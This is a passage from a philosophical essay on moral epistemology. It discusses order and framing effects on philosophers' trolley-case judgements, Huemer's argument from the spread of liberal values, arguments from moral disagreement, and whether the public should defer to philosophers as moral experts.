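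A debunking explanation reduces the likelihood ratio towards 1, so that agreement stops being evidence for a belief, but it does not show that the belief is false. Realists can accept this for many moral beliefs, because they need only some moral beliefs to come from a reliable source, but they then have to say which ones.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

To test whether philosophers correct for irrelevant influences on their judgement, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups moral puzzles in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' answers about as much as the other groups'.

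In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two trolley cases on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One case involved switching the trolley, and the other involved pushing someone into its path or, for half the participants, using a lever to drop the person there.

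Participants rated switching 3.2 on average if they saw it first and 4.2 if they saw it second. The share who rated it the same as pushing was 24 per cent when switching came first and 45 per cent when pushing did. The order affected philosophers no less than other people. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated their two cases the same if switching came first and 56 per cent if it came second.

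Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a good chance to resist the effect. They asked half the participants to think about different versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This did not detectably reduce the effect, and neither did familiarity with the trolley problem or having a stable opinion about it beforehand.

Wording mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Across this and a similar scenario about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers preferred the gamble when the options gave the number of people who would "be saved", and 79 per cent preferred it when equivalent options gave the number who would "die".

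The evidence about principles is less clear. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. In the earlier study, 62 per cent of philosophers supported it after seeing the cases in one order and 46 per cent after seeing them in the other. In the follow-up, the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five biases, including the effect of wording in cases like the disease scenario. By a strict statistical test, the philosophers showed only the wording effect and the laypeople showed two of the five biases, but the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

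Order effects could produce agreement as well as instability. The switching case is older than the footbridge case, and philosophers usually learn it first. If that order makes people more likely to judge the two cases differently, it influences most philosophers in the same way. It could then explain some of their agreement that you may switch the trolley but may not push the man.

However, the trolley problem is famous because there are good arguments on both sides. A shift of one point on a seven-point scale in such a case doesn't show that philosophers would change their minds about slavery if they read the same material in a different order. The finding casts most doubt on agreement about close cases, where the majorities are already smaller.

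### Does the spread of liberal values show moral knowledge?

Huemer replies that debunkers can't explain a long historical trend toward liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes unnecessary violence and coercion. Almost every society was once illiberal by this standard. Over the past few centuries, every country has outlawed slavery, most legal systems have stopped officially sanctioning torture, women have won the vote and empires have broken up. Europe's annual murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 today.

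Natural selection can't easily explain the spread of liberal beliefs. If these beliefs had always helped people to reproduce, they should have spread long before recorded history. If they became useful only recently, there hasn't been time for genes to change. American racial attitudes shifted greatly within a few decades of the 1960s, and Huemer sees no reason to think that racists were having fewer children.

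Culture can change fast enough to produce the shift towards liberal values, but Huemer asks why so many cultures changed in the same direction. Industry might have made slavery less profitable, for example, but that wouldn't explain why women won the vote or why people came to admire conquest less. Huemer thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if separate causes had produced changes that fit one moral outlook so well. He proposes that liberalism is correct and that people have slowly recognised this by reasoning, as they recognise truths in mathematics. Liberal beliefs also oppose the favouritism towards one's own group that evolution and culture would lead us to expect.

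Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that moral views have converged, but points out that people can converge for bad reasons, such as giving in to a skilled speaker or being afraid to stand out. In an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936, people in a dark room gave very different descriptions of how a spot of light was moving, but their descriptions converged when they gave them in front of a group. Powerful societies can also make it hard for the people they rule to keep or defend their own moral views. Hassan concludes that realists need detailed history showing that good arguments caused the convergence.

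Power certainly helped end slavery. Britain used its navy and treaties to make other countries give up the slave trade, so abolition in those countries was not an independent discovery. Huemer could answer that this doesn't explain why so many people in Britain turned against a profitable trade.

A single cause could also explain many of the changes. Harman's theory, on which morality results from bargaining, predicts that moral rules will become more equal as weaker groups gain power. Education, cities and industry gave workers, women and colonised peoples more power to organise and to cause trouble, and the rules then changed in their favour. This explanation doesn't rely on coincidence or moral facts. It accounts less easily for the growing concern for animals, which can't bargain, though Harman could attribute that concern to people's wish to make their attitudes coherent.

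Huemer's argument raises the probability that some moral agreement reflects knowledge, because we should expect a liberal trend if liberalism is true and people can discover this by reasoning. The size of the increase depends on how likely the trend would have been otherwise, and the bargaining explanation makes it fairly likely. The trend is also less steady than Huemer suggests. His data on democracy come from 2011, and several countries have become less democratic since. Even if the argument works, it does not favour realism over every rival. Korsgaard, for example, thinks that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, so a constructivist like her would also expect people who reason better to converge.

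### Is disagreement evidence against moral truth?

By the rules of probability, if agreement would be evidence for moral truth, a lack of agreement must be evidence against it, but the two can differ greatly in strength. Suppose the probability that ethicists would have reached a consensus on theory by now is 10 per cent if there are moral facts and 1 per cent if there are none. A consensus would then multiply the odds of moral facts by 10. The lack of one multiplies them by 90/99, or about 0.91, which barely changes them. Moral disagreement is strong evidence against moral facts only if we have good reason to expect that such facts would have produced agreement.

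Mackie's argument from disagreement is that the variation in moral codes is better explained by people living in different ways than by most people perceiving objective values badly. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this explanation is compatible with there being moral facts. At most, it shows that we don't need moral facts to explain the variation, which removes one possible reason to believe in them.

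An opponent who wants a direct argument against realism has to add that people could discover moral facts in favourable conditions. Realists usually accept this, because moral facts that nobody could know would be of little use, but they can reply that conditions have rarely been favourable. Self-interest distorts moral opinion, and Derek Parfit argued that religion had held back moral reasoning, so secular ethics was still a young subject. This reply is plausible for society at large, but less so for Kantians and utilitarians who have spent their whole careers in secular universities.

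In 2008 McGrath used disagreement to argue for a more limited conclusion, about knowledge. She held that you do not know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that person mistaken than yourself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her target was beliefs about hotly contested questions, such as capital punishment and eating meat. The argument doesn't threaten the belief that slavery is wrong, because McGrath thinks that someone whose opinion is far outside the range of informed views need not count as an equal. It also applies to fewer questions than it first seems to, since clear majorities of ethicists agree on several disputed issues. Eating meat is a better example for her, because philosophers divide almost evenly on it.

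Disagreement might also show that a belief is true only by luck. Some philosophers think that you know something only if your way of forming the belief could not easily have led you to a false one. Because of the order effects, an ethicist who thinks that pushing is worse than switching might easily have thought otherwise if they had met the cases in a different order. Even if the ethicist's belief is true, it may not be knowledge.

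Singh (2020), in *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, defends realism by applying the argument from expert disagreement to metaethics itself. If lasting disagreement among moral philosophers shows that there are no objective moral facts, lasting disagreement about realism should show that there are no objective facts about whether realism is true, and so the denial of moral realism would not be objectively true either. Singh also cites David Brink's remark that when astronomers disagreed about black holes, nobody denied that there were facts about them.

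Singh's argument shows that disagreement alone can't establish that a subject has no facts, but it gives little support to realism, since if there were no facts about metaethics, realism would not be true either. An opponent such as Leiter can also say that the dispute in astronomy was different, because the astronomers knew what kind of observation would help settle it.

In *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, Sampson argues more generally that all these arguments depend on philosophical premises that excellent philosophers reject. One such premise is conciliationism, the view that you should become much less confident, or suspend judgement, when you find that an equally capable person disagrees with you. But capable philosophers disagree about conciliationism, so conciliationists should suspend judgement about their own view. One of them, David Christensen, accepts that they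 should not be confident of it. Another, Adam Elga, exempts conciliationism from its own rule, but this exemption is disputed too.

Sampson has a good reply to anyone who tries to prove moral scepticism from conciliationism, but that doesn't make disagreement unimportant. A doctor who learns that half of her equally skilled colleagues disagree with her reading of a scan should be less sure of it, even if philosophers never agree on a general theory of why. Realists who cite ethicists' agreement about slavery as evidence also have to count ethicists' disagreement about moral theory as some evidence, though they can argue that it is weak.

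### Should the public defer to philosophers?

Philosophers could help the public even if their agreement is weak evidence of moral truth. Mintz-Woo distinguishes strong moral experts, who reliably know which moral position is correct, from weak ones, who know the serious positions and can work out what follows from them. He argues that philosophers are well placed to be weak experts. They can explain a theory's less obvious consequences, and people can then decide whether to accept it, though two people who understand all the consequences may still weigh them differently.

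The evidence about philosophers fits this role fairly well. They have more training than most people in following arguments, and anyone who doubts a step can ask them to explain it. Analysing moral problems is also the skill that most philosophers claimed in *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*. Weak experts still have some influence on what people conclude, because they choose which consequences to mention and in what order, and order can change people's judgements.

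Suppose the family of the unconscious patient who refused blood accepts that adults may refuse any treatment, but still wants the doctor to give the transfusion. A bioethicist can point out that the principle forbids the transfusion, and the family can follow the reasoning themselves. If they respond by giving up the principle, the bioethicist can add that nearly all bioethicists accept it. That agreement is some evidence for the principle, but the family would be right to ask how so many bioethicists came to accept it, and whether they would have accepted it even if it were false.
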